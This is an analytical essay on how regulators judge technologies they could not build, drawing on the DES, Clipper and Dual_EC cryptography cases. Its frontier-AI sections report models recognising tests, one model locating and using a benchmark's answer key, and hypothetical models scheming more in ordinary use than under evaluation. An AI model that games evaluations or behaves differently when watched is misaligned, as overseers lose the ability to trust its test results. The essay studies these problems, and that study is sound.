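# Can regulators credibly evaluate systems they lack the expertise to build?

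## What it means to judge a system you could not build

Governments license, certify and sometimes forbid technologies that their own officials could not make. An aviation authority approves airliners without having built one, and a bank supervisor judges a pricing model that took a team of mathematicians years to write. This is difficult because the people who know a new technology best usually work for the firm that sells it. They learned by building it, much of what they learned never left the firm, and the firm can often pay them more than a ministry could. In a few fields, such as codebreaking and satellite reconnaissance, many of the best experts worked for secret state agencies instead, and a civilian regulator had to depend on another arm of its own government.

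Artificial intelligence has made the problem pressing again. Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are very large neural networks that companies train on text and other data. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write the resulting behaviour directly and cannot determine it simply by inspecting the finished network. In the European Union, the national authorities that supervise AI under the AI Act have limited or no technical expertise in assessing it, depending on the country, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026). Developers are expert at building AI systems but may not know how to assess them beyond immediate measures of performance, so hiring developers would not automatically give a regulator the expertise to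 evaluate these systems.

### What makes an evaluation credible

In this report, an evaluation is credible if the evaluator could have found a serious fault and would have reported it, and if outsiders have reason to believe both. Any one of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

An honest and independent evaluator may be unable to find a system's faults. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. According to a forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, could get no meaningful results from an Anthropic model for this reason. Declining was right, but a government that had been counting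 on the assessment would have had no basis for a decision.

Reporting fails when the evaluator has something to lose by speaking. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and how researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or receiving legal threats. Suppose a small testing group finds a serious fault a week before release but needs the developer's permission to test its next model. The group may soften its report, however skilled it is. The extreme case is a company that assesses itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes this arrangement in the leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, under which the companies write the standards, run the tests and decide how to act on the results.

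The last condition was not met for COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in sentencing, with written warnings and a bar on treating its score as decisive. The maker kept the method a trade secret, so the court could not verify it, and the defendant had no way to find out how thoroughly the maker had tested it. Later research found the tool little or no better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. As Rost points out, anyone with statistical training could have assessed it if given access, so the obstacle was lack of access rather than lack of expertise.

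Access matters for frontier models too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, and argues that wider access would lead to fewer missed faults and more trust in the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party tests have been run through external interfaces, whereas assessors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing. Studies cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggest that tests of a model's outputs alone miss some risks. But even a regulator with full access has to know what to look at.

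### Building a thing and talking to its builders

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) offers useful terms for what a regulator might know, drawn from the sociology of science. A sociologist who sets out to study a physics laboratory begins with no expertise in physics and over time gains interactional expertise, which the paper defines as enough "to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". Sociologists rarely acquire contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the science itself. For a regulator, interactional expertise would mean being able to question the people who design the cipher or train the model, and contributory expertise would mean being able to do that work.

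Neither kind of expertise depends on a certificate. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells in northern England, the sociologist Brian Wynne found that local sheep farmers knew a great deal about sheep, and about how rainwater behaves on the fells, that was relevant to limiting the damage. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists had. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to absorb what the farmers knew. Regulators can fail in the same way if they know too little to understand what others are willing to tell them.

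*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives evidence that a person can gain considerable understanding of a field just by talking with its experts, which is known as interactional expertise. Harry Collins spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists and then passed as one in an imitation game, in which judges compare the answers of a real expert and a pretender. The conditions favoured him, because the rules barred mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. But peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on interactional expertise all the time.

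An argument Collins had in 2000 shows how someone who could not build a system can still question its design. Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long, held that a 40-metre prototype had already settled the fundamental questions about noise. The prototype was quiet enough, he argued, and a hundredfold increase in length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the instrument, which the large machines would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he classed it as technical noise, which would be tedious to remove but did not threaten the design. Collins was drawing on the case made by Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and questioning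 experts well depends partly on knowing which of them disagree and about what.

Collins had pressed a point, but he thought the decision belonged to Barish, who had to take responsibility for it. He imagined that if gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines, doubts that physicists had reasonably set aside for their own purposes would matter to everyone else, and interactional expertise might deserve more weight. Safety regulators nearly always deal with cases like this, where the doubts matter to people outside the field.

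The standard is demanding, though. Collins and Evans warn against "interactional expertise lite", the kind people claim because they have read about a subject or care about it deeply. One of their tests is whether a person knows, without explanation, which publications the specialists take seriously. They also suggest, though the idea still needs testing, that interactional expertise decays without regular contact with practitioners. Many of those practitioners work for the firms a regulator oversees, so this contact can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry rather than the public. Capture can result from incentives such as the hope of a later job, a shared outlook, or dependence on the industry's information.

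Rost draws on two philosophers to argue that interactional expertise starts to fall short for frontier AI. John Hardwig held that it is rational to trust experts whose reasoning one cannot check, because experts belong to a community whose members cross-examine each other. Alvin Goldman turned this into tests that a layperson can apply: how the expert fares against rivals, whether other experts agree, how accurate the expert has been, and whether the expert has a conflict of interest. According to Rost, a frontier model has no such community of peers, and its track record comes largely from evaluations it can learn to game.

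I think this needs splitting in two.

Goldman's tests still work on the people who build the model, because those people have rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic have even assessed the safety of each other's systems. The argument applies more strongly to what those people can tell an official. An official who talks with practitioners can learn at most what they know, and a model's developers often cannot explain why it did what it did. Even an official who could pass for one of their engineers would share that ignorance. Rost's own evidence is thin, as the paper concedes, because one analyst rated six arrangements and the ratings cannot separate the effect of capable systems from the effect of weak institutions.

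### When checking is easier than building

Someone who could not build a system may still be able to check it. A person who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will make 22 failed divisions before reaching 83. Checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication and does not require knowing how anyone found the factors. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while finding the factors can require a research project. Similarly, an inspector can load-test a bridge by parking heavy lorries along the deck and measuring how far it sags, which takes much less skill than designing the bridge.

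Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that nuclear inspectors, who count centrifuges and measure isotopic ratios, need not be as capable as the people they inspect. Rost also notes that legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target. In both cases, somebody has defined success in advance, a manageable number of measurements can show whether it has been achieved, and the thing being inspected does not behave differently for the inspector.

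Testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 uses therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure. If the public then uses it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs roughly 3/p trials without a failure, which is about 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. Builders can supplement the trials by using their knowledge of the design to reason about why a part should hold, but outsiders lack that knowledge.

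An AI model might even keep its failures rare on purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test of whether the model could take harmful actions so rarely that pre-release testing would miss them. Anthropic had little confidence in the results because the test clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability. It had no alternative ready, so even the company that built the model could not reliably check for this ability.

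Tests can also miss faults that nobody has specified. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, carried traffic for four months in 1940 before a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted its deck apart. Its designers had allowed for weight and for the steady pressure of wind, and a load test would have found nothing wrong. Tests of AI models have the same limit. As Rost notes, they can show that a model has a particular capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

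Evaluators are in the worst position when the system they are judging responds to being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. AI models can recognize tests without anyone programming them to do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of test sessions and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Because the models were asked to identify the tests, the study does not show how often they would do so unprompted or act on it.

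AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, inferred from the questions' odd specificity that they came from a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this incident and measures the general problem by subtracting the rate of a behaviour under conditions like ordinary use from its rate under test-like conditions. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and the safety limit is 10 per cent. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, so the model passes the test even though it exceeds the limit in use.

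Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that averaging cannot expose such a gap. A model that behaves perfectly in every test-like case and badly in every ordinary one scores one half over an even mixture of the two. So does a model that behaves well half the time everywhere. Only measuring the two conditions separately can distinguish these models, and before release an evaluator may struggle to imitate ordinary use convincingly.

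Researchers have not settled how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In one experiment collected in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserting or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Another, on open-weight reasoning models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), found at most small effects on their answers. For now, a clean result from a model that can spot tests is weaker evidence than it appears, and nobody can say how much weaker.

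### What regulators use in place of builders' knowledge

Regulators of systems as different as ciphers and airliners have used much the same substitutes for their own expertise. They can borrow experts from another public body, a university or a testing group, but must then trust people whose interests may differ from their own. They can also invite anyone to try to break a published design. This draws on contributory expertise wherever it exists and lets outsiders watch, but it works only if the maker is willing to publish and the faults are of a kind that attackers can demonstrate.

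Checking a system's outcomes takes less expertise than checking how it works. A bank supervisor can compare a risk model's past forecasts with what then happened, which bankers call backtesting, without following all of the mathematics. This works less well for rare disasters, because there are very few outcomes to compare. Rules that need little judgement, such as a limit on the sharpness of commercial satellite images, are easy to apply, but someone must first know enough to set the limit in the right place.

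Delegation and hiring bring a regulator closest to the industry. Aviation authorities let some of a manufacturer's own employees, known as designees, check compliance on their behalf, and the sociologist John Downer argues that such regulators end up assessing the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft. Recruits from industry bring the builders' knowledge into the agency, along with their own outlook. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for an AI company, urge agencies to hire more engineers, AI researchers and cryptographers from companies, universities and elsewhere. They expect such staff to make agencies more comfortable changing their rules to accommodate AI.

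## The Data Encryption Standard and the Clipper chip

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a computer, the message and the key are both strings of bits. The sender's machine combines them in a fixed series of steps, and the receiver's machine reverses those steps with the same key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key can take 2⁵⁶ values, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who knows the steps can always try every key, and against a good cipher no other method is faster.

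An agency judging a cipher therefore has to ask how long a search through the keys would take and whether there is a shortcut. It can roughly estimate the search time with arithmetic and a guess about computer prices. Looking for shortcuts requires codebreakers, and in the early 1970s nearly all of America's serious codebreakers worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

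### Borrowed codebreakers

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out to choose a cipher for unclassified data. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* recounts how the bureau made up for its lack of cryptographers. Ruth Davis, who ran its computer institute, asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. In 1973 the bureau hired Dennis Branstad, who came from the NSA, to lead the project.

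The first call for designs produced nothing suitable. A second, in August 1974, brought in a cipher from IBM, which had been working on encryption for cash machines. Dickie George, who sat on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency had decided early on not to enter a cipher of its own because "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust". He said only one other entry was acceptable, and managing its keys would have been "horrendous". The bureau published IBM's design in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

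DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key, passes the result through eight small substitution tables, and combines the output with the other half. Each table replaces six bits with four. Don Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the tables are the only part of DES that is not linear, and that a cipher made entirely of linear steps would be easy to break. Whoever chose the numbers in the tables was therefore deciding how strong the cipher would be.

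### The 1976 workshop and the Senate inquiry

The public could read every number in the tables but had no explanation of why IBM had chosen them. In September 1976 the bureau brought together 42 people from government, industry and universities to look for weaknesses. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes the discussion. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, said that IBM had picked the numbers to make the cipher stronger. In doing so, he said, it had accidentally found classified design principles, and the NSA had asked it not to reveal them. The NSA had also asked IBM not to release details of the attacks it had tried.

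This did not satisfy John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use the cipher for large transfers of money. Scantlin knew how the cipher worked, "but not why it works", and worried that the tables hid a trap door, a secret weakness that would let the cipher's designers read messages. An official from the bureau invited the critics to report any flaw they had found. They had found none, but that proved little, because without the design principles they could not tell whether the tables hid a strength or a weakness.

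The other dispute was about the length of the key. Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, both at Stanford, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in roughly a day. They published the estimate in a 1977 paper, which O'Reilly's *7.5 Breaking DES* describes. For a machine with a million chips to try every key in a day, each chip would have to test more than 800,000 keys a second. Tuchman thought the machine would cost ten times as much, could not be ready before 1981 and would probably fail. An earlier workshop had estimated that it would cost at least $72 million and be completed in 1990. Hellman replied that computers were becoming ten times faster every five years.

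A longer key would have cost little in principle, but companies that planned to make the chips had warned the bureau against it. Motorola indicated that a 10 per cent increase in complexity would delay its chip by about two years. Collins Radio said that a longer key would prevent it from making its high-speed chip. The workshop favoured adopting the standard, and even Hellman conceded that it was probably the best available at the time.

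Suspicion of the NSA persisted, and in late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began an inquiry. Its staff interviewed scientists and officials and wrote a classified study. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was adequate and had indirectly helped to develop the tables, but had not tampered with the design. The committee said it was "in no position to settle scientific arguments" about how long a key search would take, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. Investigators could establish who had put pressure on whom, but they had to rely on others' expertise to judge the cipher itself, as the bureau had.

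The participants' accounts still do not fully match. Tuchman told the workshop that the published cipher was exactly what IBM had submitted. In 2011 George said of the NSA's part, "We had to change the S-boxes", meaning the tables. Tuchman and George may have been describing different stages of the work. George also found that the NSA teams' own notes did not all agree.

The evidence about the key length is clearer. According to an internal NSA history quoted in an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, a digital library, the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The 1976 workshop concluded that 48 bits was too short for most purposes. Searching all possible 48-bit keys would be 256 times as fast as searching all possible 56-bit keys.

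### What the critics got right

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. In the first round the machine combines both messages with the same key bits, so those bits cancel out when the attacker compares the pair. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering a table without knowing the key. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the pair will differ in later rounds and use successful predictions to work out parts of the key.

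IBM's designers had planned for this attack. For any input difference, a table has 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give each output difference two pairs. IBM allowed no more than eight, so an attacker has at most a one-in-four chance of predicting the output difference at each table that the input difference reaches. Other rules spread the difference to as many tables as possible. The designers aimed for an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to predict in the best attack. If the tables behave independently, a prediction is right for all of them at most once in 4¹⁹ attempts, or about 275 billion.

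Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher needs well over 100 trillion messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible. According to Coppersmith, IBM had known of the technique by 1974 and kept quiet after talks with the NSA because it worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith had helped design the tables and was defending that work, but anyone can try the attack on the published tables and see that they resist it far better than random ones would. At the 1976 workshop, a critic from Bell Labs had asked for random tables, which would have made the cipher weaker.

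The critics were right that the key was too short. *Efficient DES Key Search*, published in 1994, gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, demonstrated a working machine that had cost less than $250,000. According to Rambus, it tested more than 92 billion keys a second and won a public contest after 56 hours. It was lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities, and an average search would have taken about four and a half days.

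The 1998 machine shows that the DES key was too short for a standard still in use two decades later, but not that Diffie and Hellman's estimate was right for 1977. If costs had fallen tenfold every five years, their $20 million machine would have cost about $1,300 by 1998. The foundation spent far more than that, although mostly on one-time research and design. George said that the NSA's evaluators had not expected DES to stay in use for so long, so nobody had provided for lengthening the key. Critics had warned in the 1970s that the standard would be hard to replace once people relied on it. Diffie (1998) expected people to use it for decades more because they had invested so much in the equipment.

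In 1977 the critics had no good way to tell which of their two suspicions was right. Both were based on the NSA's interest in reading other people's messages. The agency could certainly find a serious fault in the cipher, but outsiders had little reason to trust it to report one. Its push for a shorter key suggests that they were right to be wary. NIST later relied on the NSA again for a random-number generator called Dual_EC, with a worse result.

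Because the bureau had published the cipher, outsiders could eventually settle the matter themselves. Very few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and many who took it up later learned by attacking DES. George said that the NSA had benefited greatly from their work and no longer had a monopoly on cryptography. The bureau had created much of the expertise it had lacked, but only after it had chosen the key length.

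### Five experts and a secret cipher

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES, and government officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, as Matt Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices. This alternative was the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993.

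Clipper encrypted calls with a new NSA cipher called Skipjack. It also sent an encrypted copy of each call's key in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Two escrow agents would each hold part of the information needed to decrypt that copy, and would release it to police authorized to wiretap. NIST issued the scheme as a voluntary standard, so a civilian agency was again endorsing the NSA's work.

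This time the government kept the cipher secret. If it had published Skipjack, manufacturers could have used the cipher without the access field, and foreign governments could have studied the NSA's design methods. The government could not invite the public to attack the cipher, as the bureau had done with DES, so it invited a few outside experts to examine it in secret and report their findings publicly.

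Five accepted: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Tuchman, who had left IBM by then. They were well qualified, but their independence is more questionable. Maher was working on the AT&T telephone device that would contain the chip, Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, and Tuchman had worked with the agency on DES. NIST had also chosen whom to invite.

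The panel first met on 21 June 1993 and issued its report on 28 July, just over five weeks later. Its members met for six days in all and worked separately in between. The NSA told them that it had had dozens of people try to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. Brickell, Denning and colleagues acknowledged in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993) that an evaluation on that scale was not feasible: "Instead, we concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process."

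The panel also did some work of its own. Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning refined them with suggestions from Hellman and ran them on a supercomputer at the NSA, with help from the agency's staff. Skipjack's output looked random and showed no correlation with the key or the message. Denning found no way for differential cryptanalysis to beat a search through every key. The panel checked two likely candidates for weak keys, all zeros and all ones, and found nothing wrong. Kent compared Skipjack with the ciphers that protected classified information, and Tuchman studied how well the chip would resist attempts to take it apart.

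The panel concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack on Skipjack, and that the cipher would stay strong even if an enemy learned how it worked. It also found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than the key in DES, giving it about 17 million times as many possible values. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 36 years as breaking DES cost in 1993.

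That arithmetic is sound, but it is reassuring only if breaking DES was already too expensive in 1993. The panel assumed it was because nobody had yet shown that they could break it. The $1 million design appeared the following year. By the panel's rule, a machine at that price could, by about 2030, find a Skipjack key as quickly as that design could find a DES key.

The conclusion about shortcuts is harder to support. In five weeks, a panel can confirm that the NSA evaluated the cipher, question the people who did the work and try the publicly known attacks, but it cannot rule out an attack that only the NSA knows. This was a real possibility, because IBM's designers of DES had known about differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before it became public. A similar panel testing DES in 1976 with only published methods could not have told strong tables from weak ones. Secrecy also prevented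 outsiders from repeating the panel's tests, so they had to trust five people who were themselves largely trusting the NSA. Outsiders are likewise unable to repeat tests of AI models that use classified benchmarks.

### The part the panel put off

Skipjack was only one part of the system. The panel had begun to look at the access field, the storage of keys and the chip's resistance to tampering, but some of those parts were still being designed. It promised to cover them in a final report. It is unclear whether that report ever appeared. Copies of the interim report are easy to find, but a search for the final report found nothing.

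In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and had no access to the secret design, found a serious fault in the access field. The NSA had supplied sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that Blaze could publish the results of any experiments. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid access field, and it tested validity with a checksum, a short number computed from other data. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that this was too few to stop a determined user from passing off a useless field as a valid one. The user would still have Skipjack's protection, but the police could not recover the key.

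Blaze sent a draft to the NSA, where his contacts were "extremely good natured" about it, and the story soon reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The agency had good reason to want this safeguard to work, because the flaw harmed the government and left users' secrets safe. It is unclear whether the designers overlooked the flaw or knowingly accepted it. If they overlooked it, even a skilled evaluator with the right incentives needed an outsider with a sample card to find it.

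Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. It required special hardware when software could increasingly do the same job almost for free, and the store of keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the system.

### Skipjack in the open

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The next day, "after several hours of analysis", Biham, Alex Biryukov and colleagues posted *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). They could break a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. They also noticed that changing one input bit to Skipjack's table sometimes changed only one output bit, which IBM's designers had ruled out for DES. Within months, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had extended the result to 31 rounds.

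Neither attack broke the full cipher, so the panel's conclusion about shortcuts still held. But designers usually add spare rounds because attacks tend to improve, and an attack on 31 of 32 rounds leaves only one to spare. On the first day, Biham and colleagues had already suggested that the design might lack "huge margins of safety". The panel had not reported how large the margin was. A bank choosing a cipher in 1993 would have wanted to know, since it might have to rely on its choice for decades, but outsiders could not begin to measure the margin until the cipher was public, and by then the government had abandoned Clipper.

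## The Dual_EC generator and open cryptographic competitions

While the government was promoting Clipper, only five invited outsiders could study Skipjack. The NSA also designed Dual_EC, a random-number generator. NIST published every step of it, so anyone could study it, but it very probably contained a back door.

### How the back door worked

Computers use random numbers to choose encryption keys, and if an attacker can predict those numbers, the length of the key hardly matters. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, left a widely used random number generator with only 32,768 possible starting points. An attacker could try every key of a given type that such a machine might produce.

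Computers collect a small amount of real unpredictability, for example from electrical noise, and a generator turns it into as many random-looking numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a hidden number, called its state, and at each step it computes an output from the state and then updates the state. Seeing some outputs must not help anyone predict later ones, because computers send some of them in the open. When a browser connects to a bank, each side sends the other a fresh random number before encryption begins, and may then use the generator that produced that number to make a secret key.

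Dual_EC used an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding together n copies of a point P gives the point nP. A computer can find nP quickly even when n is 77 digits long, but when NIST adopted Dual_EC, nobody had published a practical way to find n from P and nP.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q. If s is the state and x(A) means the horizontal coordinate of a point A, then one step of the generator is:

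output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked Q first, then picked a secret number d and set P equal to dQ. From an output, which is the horizontal coordinate of sQ, that person can work out the point itself. (Two points share the coordinate, but either will do.) Multiplying the point by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state. The person can now compute every later output just as the generator does. In practice Dual_EC dropped 16 of the 256 bits of each output, so an attacker had to try up to 65,536 ways of filling them in and see which one predicted the next output. That is little work for a computer.

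The two points look ordinary to anyone who does not know d, and finding d means solving the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic curves useful in cryptography. Outsiders could therefore prove that a back door was possible, but could not find out whether anyone knew d. The designer could have removed the suspicion by deriving the points from a public starting value with a hash function, because anyone can repeat that calculation and the designer cannot control its result.

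### Seven years as a standard

Dual_EC reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. The committee began work on random-number generators in 1998 and added Dual_EC, the NSA's design, in 2003. NIST took part in that work and started its own guideline in 2005. It published the guideline in 2006 with Dual_EC as one of four approved generators.

By then specialists had noticed two problems. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers to NIST, found in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that members of X9 had known about the possible back door since 2005. A patent application from January of that year described the secret number as an "escrow key" and explained how to choose the points so that nobody would have one. In 2006 researchers showed that Dual_EC's outputs were slightly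 biased and failed statistical tests.

Dropping more bits from each output would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical, because each extra bit dropped doubles the number of guesses an attacker must make. Dropping 80 bits instead of 16 would have raised that number from 65,536 to about a trillion trillion. The NSA argued that the bias did not need fixing, and NIST agreed to leave the generator unchanged.

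In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought it to a wider audience in *Wired* that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and had no plans to withdraw the generator. Its guideline let users generate their own points but advised them to use the NSA's.

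In September 2013, newspapers published material from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about an NSA programme to "[i]nsert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. Within days, NIST recommended that people stop using Dual_EC. It removed the generator from its draft guideline in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015.

Few products may have used Dual_EC, but it was the default in some versions of a popular toolkit from RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

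One of the 2014 reviewers, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, warned that others besides the NSA might benefit. A malicious employee at a manufacturer, for example, could replace the points with a pair for which they knew the secret number. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC with a Q that Juniper had chosen, and outside researchers found that somebody had replaced it in 2012. Whoever did that could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private.

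### Why NIST went along

NIST's director asked for the review in February 2014. The advisers recruited seven experts, including Felten, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel and Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher. Each wrote a separate report because federal rules on advisory committees prevented them from issuing a joint one. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and Rivest thought it almost certain.

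NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked themselves whether they thought the generator had a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve a generator that could have one. They had thought a back door unlikely, and they knew the Defense Department was already using the generator as the NSA had specified it. In October 2004, somebody at NIST had asked where the generator's points came from. According to Preneel, Cygnacom, the company that answered, said the NSA had told it not to discuss this.

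Nobody on NIST's staff was an expert on elliptic curves. The staff were also short of time and concentrated on the generators built from ordinary ciphers, which they understood. But this gap in expertise does not fully explain the mistake. The attack takes a few lines of algebra, and others had already explained it to NIST. Its staff needed only enough interactional expertise to see that the NSA had not answered the objection. Felten thinks they deferred to the NSA because it knew so much more about elliptic curves.

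The NSA had earned some of that trust. Felten credits it with strengthening the tables in DES and improving another standard, the Secure Hash Algorithm. A layperson who applied Alvin Goldman's tests would have found that the NSA had a good record and a serious conflict of interest, and NIST gave more weight to the record.

The experts had only about two months for the review, and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting. They could see the NSA's correspondence with NIST only after the NSA had cleared it. Most of them accepted that NIST had acted in good faith. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent and that there was too little evidence to say whether it had been complicit. The account of what NIST's staff believed comes largely from the staff themselves, although the experts found them unusually candid.

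The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", either by itself or by engaging the cryptographic community. NIST would have needed many more people to do this alone. Rivest wrote that it had just a handful of cryptographers and suggested a team of about 40.

In its 2015 response, NIST said that it had put another $6 million into cryptographic work and would review its agreement with the NSA. It promised to publish every comment on its draft standards, including the NSA's, unless there was a legal obstacle. That exception is large for the NSA, whose reasons are often classified. NIST also created a right of appeal, but only for complaints that it had not followed its procedures, so no one could appeal on the ground that a generator was unsafe.

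### Letting rivals attack each other's designs

The reviewers had a better model in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES. Rivest called it "perhaps the jewel" among NIST's standards. In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher, and the following year it accepted 15 candidates. Each team had to publish its design and had a strong motive to break everyone else's. When Deutsche Telekom presented its entry, Magenta, at the first conference, several cryptographers in the audience quickly found weaknesses.

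NIST narrowed the field to five ciphers and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. They had built its substitution table from a standard algebraic operation and explained why, so people did not have to wonder where the numbers came from, as they had with DES. The NSA took part and helped test how fast the finalists ran in hardware, but NIST did not have to rely on it to judge which ciphers were strong.

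NIST still had to use its own judgement, because all five finalists seemed secure enough. Some cryptographers considered Serpent a more cautious choice than Rijndael because it had 32 rounds, but Rijndael was faster. NIST's staff could weigh speed against safety margin using hundreds of pages of analysis by people who had tried to break both ciphers.

NIST held another contest for SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of files, and in 2016 it began one for ciphers and signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Large quantum computers could break most of the schemes now used for signatures and for agreeing on keys. The 2016 contest led to three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

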